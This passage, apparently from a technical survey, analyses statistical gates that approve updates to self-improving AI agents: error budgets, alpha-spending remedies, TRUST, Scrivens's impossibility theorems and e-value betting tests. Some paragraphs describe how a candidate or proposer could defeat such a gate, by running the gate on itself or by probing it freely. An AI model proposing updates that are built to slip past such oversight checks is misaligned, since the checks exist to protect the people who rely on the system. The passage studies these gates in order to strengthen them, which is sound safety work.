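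The way to do this is to spend until the marginal gain per unit of error, v_k T_k′(δ_k), is the same at every step that gets any of the budget. If one step had a higher marginal gain than another, moving a little of the budget to it would increase the total. (This assumes diminishing returns, so that each T_k rises less and less steeply.)

Suppose there are two steps with values 1 and 3, and T(δ) = √δ at both. An even split of B = 0.05 gives each step 0.025, for a total value of 0.158 + 3 × 0.158 = 0.632. The marginal gains are then about 3.2 at the first step and 9.5 at the second, so the second should get more. They become equal, at about 7.1, when the first step gets 0.005 and the second 0.045. The total value is then 0.071 + 3 × 0.212 = 0.707, an improvement of 12%. The second step is worth three times as much as the first and gets nine times as much of the budget, a ratio that depends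 on the shape of T.

Some errors also do more harm than others. An operator can weight each δ_k by the harm of an error at that step and equalize the gain per unit of expected harm. The budget then limits expected harm instead of the probability of an error. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* adds similar weights to the false discovery rate.

In practice the operator rarely knows what later candidates will be worth. One approach is to set a single minimum gain per unit of error, based on past candidates, and raise the error level for each new candidate until the marginal gain falls to that minimum. The operator must choose the level before seeing the test data and must still stop when the budget runs out. A bad estimate of value then wastes some of the budget but doesn't break the error bound.

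### Alpha-death and its remedies

Under B/[k(k+1)], the level at step 1,000 is about 500,000 times lower than at step 1. If the team gathers the same amount of evidence for every candidate, late candidates have little chance of passing, however good they are. Statisticians call this alpha-death, after the symbol for the test level. Wu and colleagues calculated that, for a modest improvement and a limit of 512 observations, their test accepts the improvement 28.7% of the time at a level of 0.05, but only 4.6% of the time at the level for step 10. With the same data, a better test could raise that 4.6% to at most 14.6%.

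One answer is to collect more evidence, which a later section covers. The other is to waste less of the budget. Tian and Ramdas identify two sources of waste in plain alpha-spending, their name for fixed levels that add up to B. The gate uses budget on good candidates, which cannot cause a false acceptance, and on candidates so bad that they had almost no chance of passing. A team can't just stop using budget on good candidates, because it doesn't know which ones they are, so each remedy relies on some indirect sign.

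When the gate accepts a candidate, **online fallback** passes that candidate's level on to later steps. With B = 0.05 and the schedule B/[k(k+1)], the first two levels are 0.025 and 0.0083. If the gate accepts the first candidate and its whole level passes to the next step, the second candidate's level becomes 0.025 + 0.0083 = 0.0333.

The familywise bound still holds because, until the first false acceptance, every level passed on comes from a good candidate, so the levels used on bad candidates up to that point add up to at most B. After the first false acceptance, a familywise error has already occurred, so passing on that candidate's level doesn't raise the familywise error probability, but it can push the expected number of errors above B. Tian and Ramdas prove that the method works whatever the dependence between tests. In their simulations, it helped noticeably only when good candidates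 were concentrated at the start. When good and bad candidates were mixed evenly, it did about as well as plain alpha-spending.

**Adaptive spending** moves the gate to the next, lower level in its schedule only after a p-value above some threshold λ. The p-value is the probability of evidence at least this favourable if the candidate were only just bad enough to count as bad. Jankovic, Fischer and Brannath (2025), in *Asymptotic Online FWER Control for Dependent Test Statistics*, give the rule as α_i = B(1 − λ)γ_t, where the γ's are a schedule that adds up to 1 and t is 1 plus the number of earlier p-values above λ. A bad candidate's p-value exceeds λ with probability at least 1 − λ, so multiplying every level by 1 − λ compensates for the bad candidates whose p-values are at or below λ by chance and therefore don't lower the level.

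The gain can be large. Suppose 80% of candidates are good and nearly always get p-values below λ = 0.5, while half of the bad ones do. The gate then moves down its schedule at only one step in ten. At step 1,000 it is near the hundredth entry, and with γ_k = 1/[k(k+1)] its level is almost 50 times higher than under plain alpha-spending. ADDIS-Spending, a further version, also doesn't move down the schedule for very high p-values, which usually come from clearly bad candidates.

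Adaptive spending needs each bad candidate's p-value to be valid given the earlier p-values. Jankovic and colleagues show that positive correlation can break this condition, because one lucky low p-value makes another more likely and also stops the gate from lowering the next significance level. Clinical trials that compare several treatments with one control group have this problem, and a gate that scores every update on the same benchmark might too. Testing each frozen candidate on fresh data, as in Wu and colleagues' protocol, would meet the condition. Jankovic and colleagues offer a remedy for dependent tests, but its guarantee generally holds only in the limit of large samples.

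**Closed procedures** test groups of candidates. For every possible group, the gate tests the claim that all the candidates in it are bad, using a test with at most a 5% chance of rejecting that claim if it is true. The gate accepts a candidate only if it rejects the claim for every group containing that candidate. One of these groups consists of exactly the bad candidates. Accepting any bad candidate requires rejecting the true claim about that group, so the chance of any false acceptance is at most 5%.

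Future candidates belong to groups too, so a later candidate can force the gate to reverse an earlier acceptance. Suppose the test of candidate 1 alone requires a p-value below 0.05, while the test of candidates 1 and 2 together requires either p-value to be below 0.025. If the first p-value is 0.04, the gate might accept candidate 1 and then have to take it back when candidate 2 arrives. *The Online Closure Principle* (Fischer, Bofill Roig and Brannath, 2023) rules this out by requiring that any rejection of a group's claim still stand when later candidates join the group. The paper also proves that every online procedure with a familywise guarantee can be written in this form. The principle can therefore help find improvements to existing gates, but it needs a valid test for each group, and the number of groups doubles with every candidate.

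**Alpha-investing** goes further and gives up the familywise guarantee. Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, describe the original rule, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008. The gate starts with some "wealth", loses a little more than α_j when it rejects candidate j, and gains some when it accepts one. With a 5% limit, rejecting a candidate tested at level 0.01 reduces the wealth by 0.0101, and accepting one adds up to 0.05, enough for nearly five more such rejections. The gate can continue indefinitely if it accepts candidates often enough.

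This rule bounds roughly the expected number of false acceptances divided by the expected number of acceptances, provided that each test's error rate holds given the earlier decisions. Some later versions bound the false discovery rate itself but need independent p-values. Xu and Ramdas's SupLORD procedure drops that requirement, and its guarantee also holds if the operator stops in response to the results. Under all these rules, though, the gate earns the same reward for a false acceptance as for a correct one, because it can't distinguish them. Accepting one bad update therefore makes it easier for the next to pass, which is a poor property when harm is irreversible.

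Alpha-investing can also run out of wealth if good candidates are rare, a problem called alpha-death. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) calls this the biggest practical problem for its application and avoids it by discounting the past. A self-improving system could face the same problem once it has found most of the easy improvements.

None of these remedies deals with test data that no longer represent current conditions. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* notes that the error control in Feng and colleagues' earlier work holds only if the data distribution stays the same.

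### TRUST and the false evolution rate

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a gate for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory, tools and workflows. TRUST limits the false evolution rate, which is the expected share of accepted updates that lower the agent's true average score by at least a tolerance ε.

TRUST runs for a fixed number of rounds T with a total budget q, and each round goes as follows:

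1. The gate takes a fraction of the remaining budget as the charge for this round. By default this is an equal share for each remaining round, but a language model can raise or lower it after reading the candidate and the history.
2. The test level is the charge multiplied by one more than the number of updates accepted so far, up to a cap.
3. The gate compares the candidate with the current agent on validation tasks and builds up an e-value, a measure of evidence that a later section explains. It accepts the candidate if the e-value reaches 1 divided by the test level.

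In the experiments, q was 0.30 and T was 30, so the default charge was 0.01 per round. The first candidate would need an e-value of 100, while a candidate after five acceptances would be tested at 0.06 and need about 17.

The bound follows from the second step. If the gate accepts a bad update after R earlier acceptances, the final number of acceptances is at least R + 1, so this update adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the final share. A bad update passes with probability at most (R + 1) times the charge. The factors R + 1 and 1/(R + 1) cancel, so each round adds at most its charge to the expected share, and the charges total at most q. The bound holds whatever the language model recommends, as long as it makes the recommendation before the validation data come in.

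Gao and colleagues tested the gate on HotpotQA (questions that require several pieces of information), DROP (reading comprehension with some arithmetic) and APPS (programming problems), using two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. They ran each combination of benchmark and model five times, and the table gives averages over the six combinations. PACE tests each candidate separately with no lifetime budget, and the two SGM gates use Wu and colleagues' familywise budget.

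| Gate | Average gain in test score (percentage points) | Accepted updates that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy (accepts any higher validation score) | 23.6 | 45.59% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% |
| SGM with Bernstein test | 0 | None accepted |
| SGM with Hoeffding test | 2.8 | 0% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% |

TRUST greatly reduced the share of inferior updates compared with greedy acceptance, and its average gain was slightly higher. But PACE reduced that share just as effectively, so most of the improvement seems to come from using any proper statistical test. The reported standard errors imply that TRUST's 2.78% comes from two of its 30 runs and PACE's 1.1% from one, which is too few to rank them. TRUST's clearer advantage is that it scored higher than PACE in all six combinations. However, TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the candidates that would have improved the agent.

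The measured 2.78% is also much better than what the theorem guarantees. With these settings, the theorem guarantees only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates lower the score by 10 percentage points or more. It doesn't limit the number of such updates or the damage any one of them does. It also covers only what the score measures, so an update that raises the score while making the agent less safe counts as an improvement.

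Smaller losses don't count toward the false evolution rate, but they can add up. Five accepted updates that each lower the score by 9 points would lower it by 45 points in total, with a false evolution rate of zero. Feng and colleagues studied this problem, called "bio-creep". In one of their simulations, each new model was a little worse on one measure and better on another by half as much, and the measure that got worse alternated. Performance declined on both measures under a policy that compared each model only with the latest approved one, as TRUST does, but not under policies that compared it with every previously approved model. Creep was not a problem in TRUST's experiments, where the largest drop from an earlier score averaged 0.047 points, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

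The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same 200 validation examples, and Gao and colleagues have no method for estimating how large it should be. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, the share of inferior updates was 23% with no correction, 10% with the default correction and 0% with three times the default. A later section covers validation data reuse.

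## What a bounded error budget costs in useful acceptances

A gate can stay within any error budget by rejecting everything, so a low cumulative risk means little until we know how many useful candidates the gate still accepts. Wu and colleagues likewise want readers to judge their error bound together with useful acceptances and the resources needed to gather evidence. How many useful candidates a gate must reject to stay within a given budget depends on how well its measurements distinguish safe candidates from unsafe ones.

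### The best trade-off at a single step

Most gates turn their measurements into a score and accept candidates above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both δ and the TPR. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the TPR for each value of δ. From here on, it means the best curve that any gate could get from the same measurements. A gate that accepts at random has a TPR equal to its δ, and better measurements lift the curve further above the line TPR = δ.

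By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), a gate achieves the highest possible TPR for a given δ if it accepts whenever the likelihood ratio L(x) exceeds a cutoff c chosen to give that δ. L(x) is how many times more likely the measurement x is for a safe candidate than for an unsafe one.

To see why, suppose another gate has the same δ but accepts a different set of candidates. It must reject some that the first gate accepts and accept others in their place. The candidates it rejects have ratios above c, so rejecting enough of them to lower the false-acceptance rate by 0.001 lowers the TPR by more than 0.001c. The candidates it adds have ratios of at most c, so bringing the false-acceptance rate back up by 0.001 raises the TPR by at most 0.001c, and the swap can't increase the TPR overall.

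The cutoff c is also the slope of the ROC curve, since relaxing the gate slightly adds candidates whose ratio is about c. As the gate becomes more lenient, c falls and the curve flattens. The curve is therefore concave, which gives the diminishing returns assumed in the previous section.

### Gaussian measurements

In the simplest case, the gate uses a single measurement x, which has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with the same spread for safe and unsafe candidates. In units of standard deviations, x averages 0 for unsafe candidates and Δ for safe ones. The likelihood ratio is then e^(Δx − Δ²/2), which rises with x, so the best gate accepts when x exceeds some threshold t.

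Let Φ(z) be the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. An unsafe candidate exceeds t with probability δ = Φ(−t), so t = −Φ⁻¹(δ). A safe candidate exceeds t with probability Φ(Δ − t). Substituting the first result into the second gives

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ).

With Δ = 1, a gate that accepts 1% of unsafe candidates can accept at most 9.2% of safe ones. If the gate may accept only 0.01% of unsafe candidates, that limit drops to 0.33%. The gate in the running example accepts 1% of unsafe updates and half of the safe ones, which corresponds to a Δ of about 2.33.

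### The ceiling for a fixed number of decisions

Suppose a gate makes N decisions with the same ROC curve each time, and its values of δ_n add up to B. Because the curve is concave, the average of the N useful-acceptance rates is at most the rate at the average δ, which is B/N. (This is Jensen's inequality.) Scrivens calls the resulting limit Theorem 5:

U*(N, B) = N · TPR(B/N).

The gate reaches this limit by setting δ_n = B/N at every step, so dividing the budget equally is best when all steps are identical. U* is the expected number of useful acceptances if every candidate is safe, and Σδ_n is the expected number of false acceptances if every candidate is unsafe. If a constant share π of candidates is unsafe, the gate is expected to make (1 − π)U* useful acceptances and πB false ones.

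The table gives the ceiling for Gaussian measurements with Δ = 1. The B = 1 column is from Scrivens, and the B = 0.01 column uses the same formula.

| Decisions | Useful acceptances, B = 1 | Useful acceptances, B = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.24 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 18.3 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 | 0.87 |
| 100,000 | 54.8 | 1.34 |
| 1,000,000 | 87.2 | 1.99 |

A budget of 1 allows one false acceptance on average if every candidate is unsafe, so the union bound puts no limit below 1 on the cumulative risk. With the stricter budget, the gate would make about two useful acceptances in a million decisions on average.

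Scrivens's companion paper gives larger limits of 1.2, 3.9 and 12.4 for the first three horizons at B = 0.01. It presents them alongside the exact formula, but no single value of Δ makes that formula produce all three. They grow roughly with the square root of N, as limits from a cruder inequality would. They are valid upper limits for Δ = 1, but they overstate how useful the classifier can be by a factor of 4 to 14.

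The ceiling rises slowly because each increase in N forces the gate to be stricter. At threshold t, every accepted candidate has a likelihood ratio of at least e^(Δt − Δ²/2), which is roughly how many useful acceptances the gate gets per unit of error budget. But t grows only like √(2 ln(N/B)). At a million decisions with B = 1, t is 4.75 and the ratio at the threshold is 70. Scrivens shows that the ceiling grows subpolynomially, meaning eventually slower than any positive power of N.

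A better gate and a moderate horizon reduce the loss of useful acceptances. The team in the running example accepts about 400 useful updates a year. Tightening δ to 0.00025 would keep the cumulative risk to 5% if at most a fifth of updates are unsafe. On the Gaussian curve with Δ = 2.33, the team would then accept about 99 useful updates a year. Expected errors would fall by a factor of 40 and useful acceptances by a factor of four. If the team knows nothing about the unsafe share and has to use δ = 0.00005, it would accept about 47, roughly half as many.

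### Why useful acceptances can dry up

An indefinite deployment needs a schedule with a finite sum. Scrivens's Theorem 1 covers power-law schedules, where δ_n ≤ c/n^p for some constants c and p > 1. It states that ΣTPR_n is then also finite, provided that safe and unsafe candidates overlap enough on the gate's measurements.

The condition uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. Write E⁻ for an average over unsafe candidates. For any order α above 1, the divergence is D_α = ln(E⁻[L^α])/(α − 1). A larger α gives more weight to rare measurements that are strong evidence of safety. The theorem requires D_α to be finite for some α greater than p/(p − 1). The proof has four steps:

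1. Let A be the set of measurements that the gate accepts, and let 1_A equal 1 on that set and 0 elsewhere. Weighting unsafe candidates by L turns their distribution into that of safe candidates, so TPR = E⁻[L · 1_A]. The false-acceptance rate is δ = E⁻[1_A].
2. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product by the averages of powers of its factors. Here it gives TPR ≤ (E⁻[L^α])^(1/α) · δ^(1 − 1/α).
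3. Put β = 1 − 1/α and C = e^(βD_α). The inequality becomes TPR ≤ C · δ^β.
4. With δ_n ≤ c/n^p, the sum of the TPRs is at most C · c^β · Σ1/n^(pβ). This is finite when pβ is above 1, which is the same as α being greater than p/(p − 1).

For equal-variance Gaussians, D_α is αΔ²/2, which is finite for every α, so the theorem applies to every p above 1. With Δ = 1 and α = 3, β is 2/3 and C is e, so the bound in step 3 is 2.72 · δ^(2/3). At δ = 0.01, this gives an upper bound of 12.6% on the TPR, compared with the highest achievable TPR of 9.2%.

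A practical schedule therefore allows very few useful acceptances. Under 6B/(π²k²), one of the previous section's indefinite schedules, with B = 0.05 and Δ = 1, step 4 limits the gate to 0.95 useful acceptances over its unlimited lifetime. The exact Gaussian curve gives about 0.55. If the gate were known in advance to make only 1,000 decisions, the same budget would allow an expected 1.9.

Some designers openly accept this tradeoff. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a gate that gives each proposed edit a smaller share of a global error budget than the last, and notes that the method "favors safety over progress" and may go indefinitely without accepting a change.

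Scrivens gives a second proof, Theorem 4, that avoids Hölder's inequality. Each candidate has a p-value u, the smallest δ at which the best gate would accept it. If δ_n = c/n^p, a safe candidate with p-value u would pass only while c/n^p is at least u, or in the first (c/u)^(1/p) steps. Averaging that number over safe candidates gives a limit on ΣTPR_n. For Δ = 1 and p = 2, Scrivens reports a limit of 1.76 by this method, about 13% lower than the 2.03 given by Hölder's inequality.

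According to Theorem 3, the exponent β can't be improved. This is true if the bound has to cover every pair of distributions with a given limit on D_α. For any δ, there is a pair in which a fraction δ of unsafe candidates share one high likelihood ratio, and the best TPR for that pair is proportional to δ^β. But Scrivens's proof relies on the Gaussian curve, which falls faster than δ^β as δ shrinks. For Gaussians, any exponent below 1 gives a valid bound if the constant is large enough. A strict error budget can therefore eliminate more useful acceptances than Theorem 1 indicates.

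### Schedules that fall more slowly

Both of Scrivens's papers are single-author preprints, and the companion paper's record on the Zenodo repository lists Scrivens as an independent researcher. The proof of Theorem 1 is short and correct, but several claims based on it are overstated.

Theorem 1 doesn't cover the logarithmic schedule, 1/(n ln² n). Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier might meet both requirements under this schedule, and it does for Gaussians with any Δ above zero.

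Every accepted candidate has a likelihood ratio of at least e^(Δt − Δ²/2), so the TPR is at least δ times that bound. Under this schedule, t is roughly √(2 ln n). The k-th doubling of the deployment uses about 1.44/k² of error, as calculated earlier, and multiplying that error by roughly e^(1.18Δ√k) gives a lower bound on the useful acceptances it adds. This exponential eventually grows faster than k², so later doublings add more and more useful acceptances, and ΣTPR_n is infinite while Σδ_n stays finite.

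Useful acceptances can accumulate very slowly, though. If the schedule is scaled to a total budget of 0.05 and Δ = 1, going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps adds about 0.023 expected useful acceptances, and so does going from one million to two million. A team with this gate would formally meet both of Scrivens's demands but see almost no useful updates.

### Distributions that don't meet the condition

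The condition on D_α can also fail. Suppose safe and unsafe candidates have the same average measurement, so Δ = 0, but the variance is 1.5 for safe candidates and 1 for unsafe ones. Extreme values in either direction are then evidence of safety, so the best gate accepts when x is far from the average. This might happen if most unsafe changes fail in one typical way while safe changes differ widely.

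Here L(x) is proportional to e^(x²/6), and D_α is finite only for α below 3. Theorem 1 doesn't apply, because for p = 1.2 it requires an α above p/(p − 1) = 6. For small δ, the best TPR is proportional to δ^(2/3), apart from a slowly changing factor. With δ_n proportional to 1/n^1.2, TPR_n therefore falls roughly as 1/n^0.8, so its sum is infinite and the theorem's conclusion fails too.

This example also contradicts Theorem 4 as stated, because the theorem assumes only that D_α is finite for some α above 1. Scrivens acknowledges in the appendix that the argument requires a sufficiently large α, but wrongly claims that the hypothesis guarantees one.

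Theorem 5 has a similar problem. Scrivens calls its subpolynomial ceiling universal, but only the formula N · TPR(B/N) is general. The subpolynomial growth rate comes from the equal-variance Gaussian curve. In the unequal-variance example, the ceiling grows roughly as the cube root of N. With B = 1, it is 3.5 useful acceptances at 100 decisions, 65 at a million and about 610 at a billion, while the equal-variance ceiling with Δ = 1 is 9.24, 87 and 290 at the same points. A weaker result does hold for all overlapping distributions. With B fixed, the share of safe candidates that the gate accepts must fall to zero as N grows.

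Useful acceptances also accumulate slowly in these exceptions. With a total budget of 0.05 and p = 1.2, the gate in the unequal-variance example could make an average of about two useful acceptances in its first million decisions.

### What decides whether both demands can be met

The examples differ in how strong the evidence for safety can be. If the likelihood ratio never exceeds some number M, then TPR_n is at most Mδ_n, so total useful acceptances are at most MB for every schedule and horizon.

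If the ratio of TPR to δ has no upper limit, some schedule meets both requirements. For each whole number k, there is a δ small enough that the TPR is at least 2^k times as large. The gate can apply that δ for enough steps to use up about 1/2^k of its error budget. Each such block of steps adds roughly the same number of useful acceptances, while the total error across all blocks stays finite. Gaussian measurements have unbounded likelihood ratios, so a suitable schedule exists for any Δ above zero.

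Real gates are more likely to have a limit. Suppose one unsafe candidate in 100 looks exactly like a safe one on everything the gate measures. No measurement can then be more than 100 times as likely for a safe candidate as for an unsafe one, so M is 100. With an error budget of 0.05, the expected number of useful acceptances is at most five, however many candidates arrive and however the operator spreads the budget.

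Scrivens's pessimism about classifiers may well be justified in practice, though for a different reason from the one in Theorem 1. Whether a gate can keep accepting useful changes depends on how often unsafe candidates match the most convincing safe ones, which the average separation Δ doesn't measure.

### When the distributions change over time

As a self-improving system changes what it proposes, the distributions of its safe and unsafe candidates change too. Scrivens extends Theorem 1 to this case, claiming that if D_α stays below a fixed limit at every step, any schedule with a finite sum forces ΣTPR_n to be finite. If that were right, it would rule out the 1/(n ln² n) schedule, which has a finite sum but allows ΣTPR_n to be infinite even when the distributions stay fixed.

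The proof doesn't support the claim, because for general schedules it shows only that the first N useful-acceptance rates add up to at most a constant times N^(1−β)B^β. This bound grows with N, so it doesn't rule out an infinite total.

For power-law schedules, the extension gives the condition as p > α, but the proof of Theorem 1 requires p > α/(α − 1). With α = 1.5 and p = 2, the printed condition holds but the correct one fails, since it requires p > 3. Under the correct condition, the power-law theorem extends to changing distributions, because a common bound on D_α gives one constant C for all steps.

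The formula in Theorem 5 uses one ROC curve for all N steps, although Scrivens recommends the theorem when distributions may change and says it does not assume they stay fixed. If the gate's measurements improve halfway through, a ceiling computed from the early curve will be too low. The formula remains valid with a concave curve that lies above the ROC curve of every step.

A fixed limit on D_α also excludes gates that raise Δ from step to step by taking more measurements as they become stricter. The next section covers these gates. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyse agents that modify their own prompts, code and tools, and find that the resources required for verification and evaluation determine how far these agents can reliably improve.

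### A separate limit from self-reference

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no gate can accept all improvements and nothing else, if the gate is a program that must always finish and the candidates are programs that can run it. One possible candidate runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Accepting this candidate is a false acceptance, and rejecting it misses a real improvement. The proof doesn't involve overlapping distributions or error budgets.

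Randomness doesn't help. If a gate that flips coins were wrong with probability at most 1/3 on every candidate, another program could run through all the gate's possible coin flips, take the more likely verdict and be right every time, which the first argument shows is impossible.

This limit does not rule out meeting both of Scrivens's demands. Moser and colleagues require the right decision on every possible candidate, whereas Scrivens requires only that useful acceptances never stop. A gate could reject every candidate that tries to run the gate itself and still accept many others.

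The limit also disappears if the gate judges only bounded runs of finitely many candidates, since it can then simulate them all. But the guarantee covers only performance within those bounds. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates that each raise the bounded score and lower the true score. Their result matters most when the proposer can query the gate freely, because it may then find candidates that the gate's average error rates don't describe.

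### The classifier experiments

Scrivens's companion paper tests 18 classifier configurations on the 240-parameter robot controller. Three of them are the gates from the earlier robot experiment. The first is a small neural network trained once on 200 labelled examples. The second has the same design but is retrained every 50 steps. The third combines an adaptive classifier with a control barrier function, a formula meant to keep a controller away from forbidden states.

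Over the 500 steps, the three gates' TPRs averaged 0.42, 0.01 and 0.05, while δ averaged about 0.37, 0.03 and 0.09. The second and third gates thus accepted unsafe candidates at a higher rate than safe ones, and a gate that accepted at random with the same δ would have accepted more safe candidates. These two results are evidence that the gates were poor, and they can be explained without a limit on the best possible gate.

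The other 15 configurations used standard methods, such as logistic regression, random forests and a deeper neural network. Scrivens trained each on 1,000 examples, using the raw parameters, 13 summary features or both. Their summed δ ranged from 49 to 89 and their summed TPR from 64 to 112. The deeper network classified all its training examples correctly but did no better than the rest on new candidates. Across these configurations, safe candidates passed 1.04 to 1.54 times as often as unsafe ones.

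Scrivens repeated the test with five classifiers on three bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a reaching arm, a swimmer and a running "half-cheetah". "Safe" here meant that the average reward stayed above a threshold, so these experiments concern performance more than physical safety. The measured separations were tiny, with Δ between 0.059 and 0.091. On the half-cheetah, all five classifiers accepted unsafe candidates at a higher rate than safe ones. If the measurements are Gaussian with Δ = 0.091, even the best gate is limited to 1.3 useful acceptances over 500 steps at B = 1, while random acceptance would give 1.

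To check that low separation wasn't the only cause, Scrivens generated artificial Gaussian data with larger values of Δ. The last column gives the ceiling over 500 steps with B = 1.

| Δ | δ of the best classifier | TPR of the best classifier | Ceiling on useful acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.418 | 0.547 | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | 0.284 | 0.653 | 15.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.220 | 0.778 | 42.0 |
| 2.0 | 0.185 | 0.864 | 95.0 |

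Most of the classifiers in these experiments, including all those in the table, ran at a fixed threshold. On candidates from an unchanging distribution, a fixed threshold gives a constant δ, and if that constant is above zero, its sum over repeated decisions is infinite. Even a classifier that wrongly accepted one unsafe candidate in a billion would have failed the test. Scrivens counts every classifier as a failure and concludes that the impossibility is structural, but the companion paper itself attributes the divergence at larger Δ to a constant δ, so that result followed from the design of the experiments.

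A better test would tighten the threshold according to a schedule and count the useful acceptances that remain. The last row of the table shows how many would be lost. At its fixed threshold, the classifier would accept about 432 of 500 safe candidates and 92 of 500 unsafe ones. A gate that used the best threshold for B = 1 would accept 95 safe candidates and 1 unsafe candidate.

The theory paper comes closer to such a test. Scrivens set four kinds of trained classifier to six values of δ at three separations. None of the 72 combinations exceeded the Hölder bound, but the bound is a theorem, so only sampling error could have made one appear to exceed it. The more informative result is that they reached 52% to 94% of the bound, which shows that ordinary trained classifiers can come fairly close to the limit when the data are this simple.

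The companion paper also includes three gates modelled on methods from safe reinforcement learning, which simulated part of each candidate's behavior before accepting or rejecting it. Over 200 steps, Scrivens found summed δ of 17, 34 and 54, and summed TPR of 49, 108 and 146, respectively. These gates accepted safe candidates about three times as often as unsafe ones, roughly double the best ratio among the 15 classifiers that used only parameters. When given access to the full safety check, two of the three made no false acceptances but needed much more computation.

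## Gathering more evidence as the allowed error shrinks

The ceilings in the previous section assume that the gate gets the same amount of evidence about every candidate. With Δ fixed at 1 and an error budget of 1, the expected number of useful acceptances in a million decisions is at most 87. The gate avoids most of that loss if it can take more measurements as it becomes stricter, because the evidence it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions.

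### How many measurements a stricter gate needs

Suppose the gate takes m independent measurements of each candidate, each with a separation of 1, and averages them. Safe and unsafe candidates still differ by 1 on average, but the standard deviation shrinks to 1/√m, so Δ becomes √m. The Gaussian formula then gives

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + √m),

which equals one half when √m = −Φ⁻¹(δ). For small δ this makes m roughly 2 ln(1/δ), or 2 ln(N/B) if the gate divides its budget equally.

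For a million decisions, the exact formula requires 23 measurements per candidate at B = 1 and 32 at B = 0.01, while the approximation gives 28 and 37. If every candidate is safe, taking 23 times as many measurements raises the expected number of useful acceptances from 87 to 500,000. Making the budget a hundred times smaller requires only nine more measurements per candidate.

The same method works for an indefinite deployment. Under the schedule B/[k(k+1)] with B = 0.05, the gate needs 4 measurements at step 1, 29 at step 1,000 and 56 at step 1,000,000. It accepts half of all safe candidates at every step, while its false-acceptance rates add up to 0.05. Scrivens's Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out because it assumes that the Rényi divergence stays below a fixed limit, and here the divergence is αm/2, which grows with the number of measurements m.

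The gate needs many more measurements when each one is weak, because m is proportional to 1/Δ². The highest separation that Scrivens measured on the simulated bodies was 0.091, which would require about 2,700 independent measurements instead of 23. Most of those classifiers also worked from the candidate's parameters, which are the same at every reading, so reading them again would add nothing. New evidence has to come from something that varies, such as further simulated runs.

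### The error floor

More measurements reduce only the errors that averaging can remove. Suppose one unsafe candidate in 1,000 produces the same measurements as a safe one, perhaps because its flaw appears only in situations that the test never creates. A gate that accepts half of the safe candidates also accepts half of these unsafe ones, so δ can't fall below 0.0005. Over a million decisions, the δ's add up to at least 500, even if the gate takes 23,000 measurements per candidate instead of 23.

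This is an error floor, the part of the false-acceptance rate that more evidence of the same kind cannot remove. If the floor stays constant above zero, the sum diverges unless the gate accepts fewer and fewer candidates of every kind, in which case the previous section's limit on total useful acceptances applies.

Errors that the measurements share have a similar effect. Suppose a tenth of each measurement's variance comes from a quirk of the candidate that affects all its measurements equally. Then Δ after m measurements is 1/√(0.1 + 0.9/m), which never exceeds about 3.16. A team that took 23 measurements and assumed their errors were independent would expect a δ of one in a million while accepting half of the safe candidates. The true δ would be about 1 in 270, and unlimited measurements would lower it only to about 1 in 1,300.

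A team lowers its floor by adding a different kind of test, one that detects the flaws the first test misses. The next section covers how to find out how high the floor is.

### E-values and betting

Taking a fixed number of measurements is wasteful when a candidate is obviously good or bad. Checking the results as they come in and stopping once they are clear would be better, but an ordinary statistical test doesn't keep its stated error rate when used this way. A team that repeated a standard 5% test after every observation, and stopped at the first pass, would eventually accept any candidate exactly as good as the current system.

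E-values solve this problem. An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 when the candidate should be rejected. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) explains it as the money won in a betting game. The current system and the candidate answer the same questions, and the gate ignores every question that both get right or both get wrong. On each remaining question, it bets half its money that the candidate was right. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5.

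The gate's money starts at 1. It rises to 2.25 after two wins, falls to 1.125 after a loss, and reaches 28.8 after eight more wins. If the candidate is no better than the current system, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected amount never rises above 1.

Ville's inequality says that in such a game the money ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. To see why, suppose the gate stops playing as soon as it has 20. Stopping early can't turn a fair game into a profitable one, so its expected money is still at most 1. If it reached 20 with a probability above 5%, its expected money would be more than 1, which is impossible. (The proof of Lévy's result earlier used the same fact.)

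The gate can therefore accept the candidate as soon as its money reaches 20, and a bad candidate has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. The gate may check after every question, stop early, or continue with fresh questions when the result is unclear, but it must choose the size of each bet before it receives the answer.

The evidence required again grows with the logarithm of one over the allowed error. A level of 0.05 requires at least eight wins in a row, and the level at step 1,000 under B/[k(k+1)], which is one in 20 million, requires at least 42. A candidate that wins 80% of its bets typically needs about 16 bets to meet the first level and about 90 to meet the second.

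A poor choice of bet size can make the test nearly useless without making it invalid. If the gate bets half its money each time, the money tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the bets. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but the gate will probably lose its money and reject it. Smaller bets suit small improvements but take longer to confirm large ones. A gate can split its starting money among several bet sizes and add up the results, but some of the money then goes to the wrong sizes.

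### The Statistical Gödel Machine protocol

The framework of Wu and colleagues, which they revised in 2026, builds such tests into a procedure for adopting changes:

1. The proposer suggests changes and may screen them on development data.
2. The system freezes one candidate, along with the current system, the score, the sampling rule and the test.
3. It opens a numbered attempt and permanently reserves part of the error budget, α_k, before any test data come in.
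4. It collects fresh paired results, comparing the candidate with the current system on the same cases.
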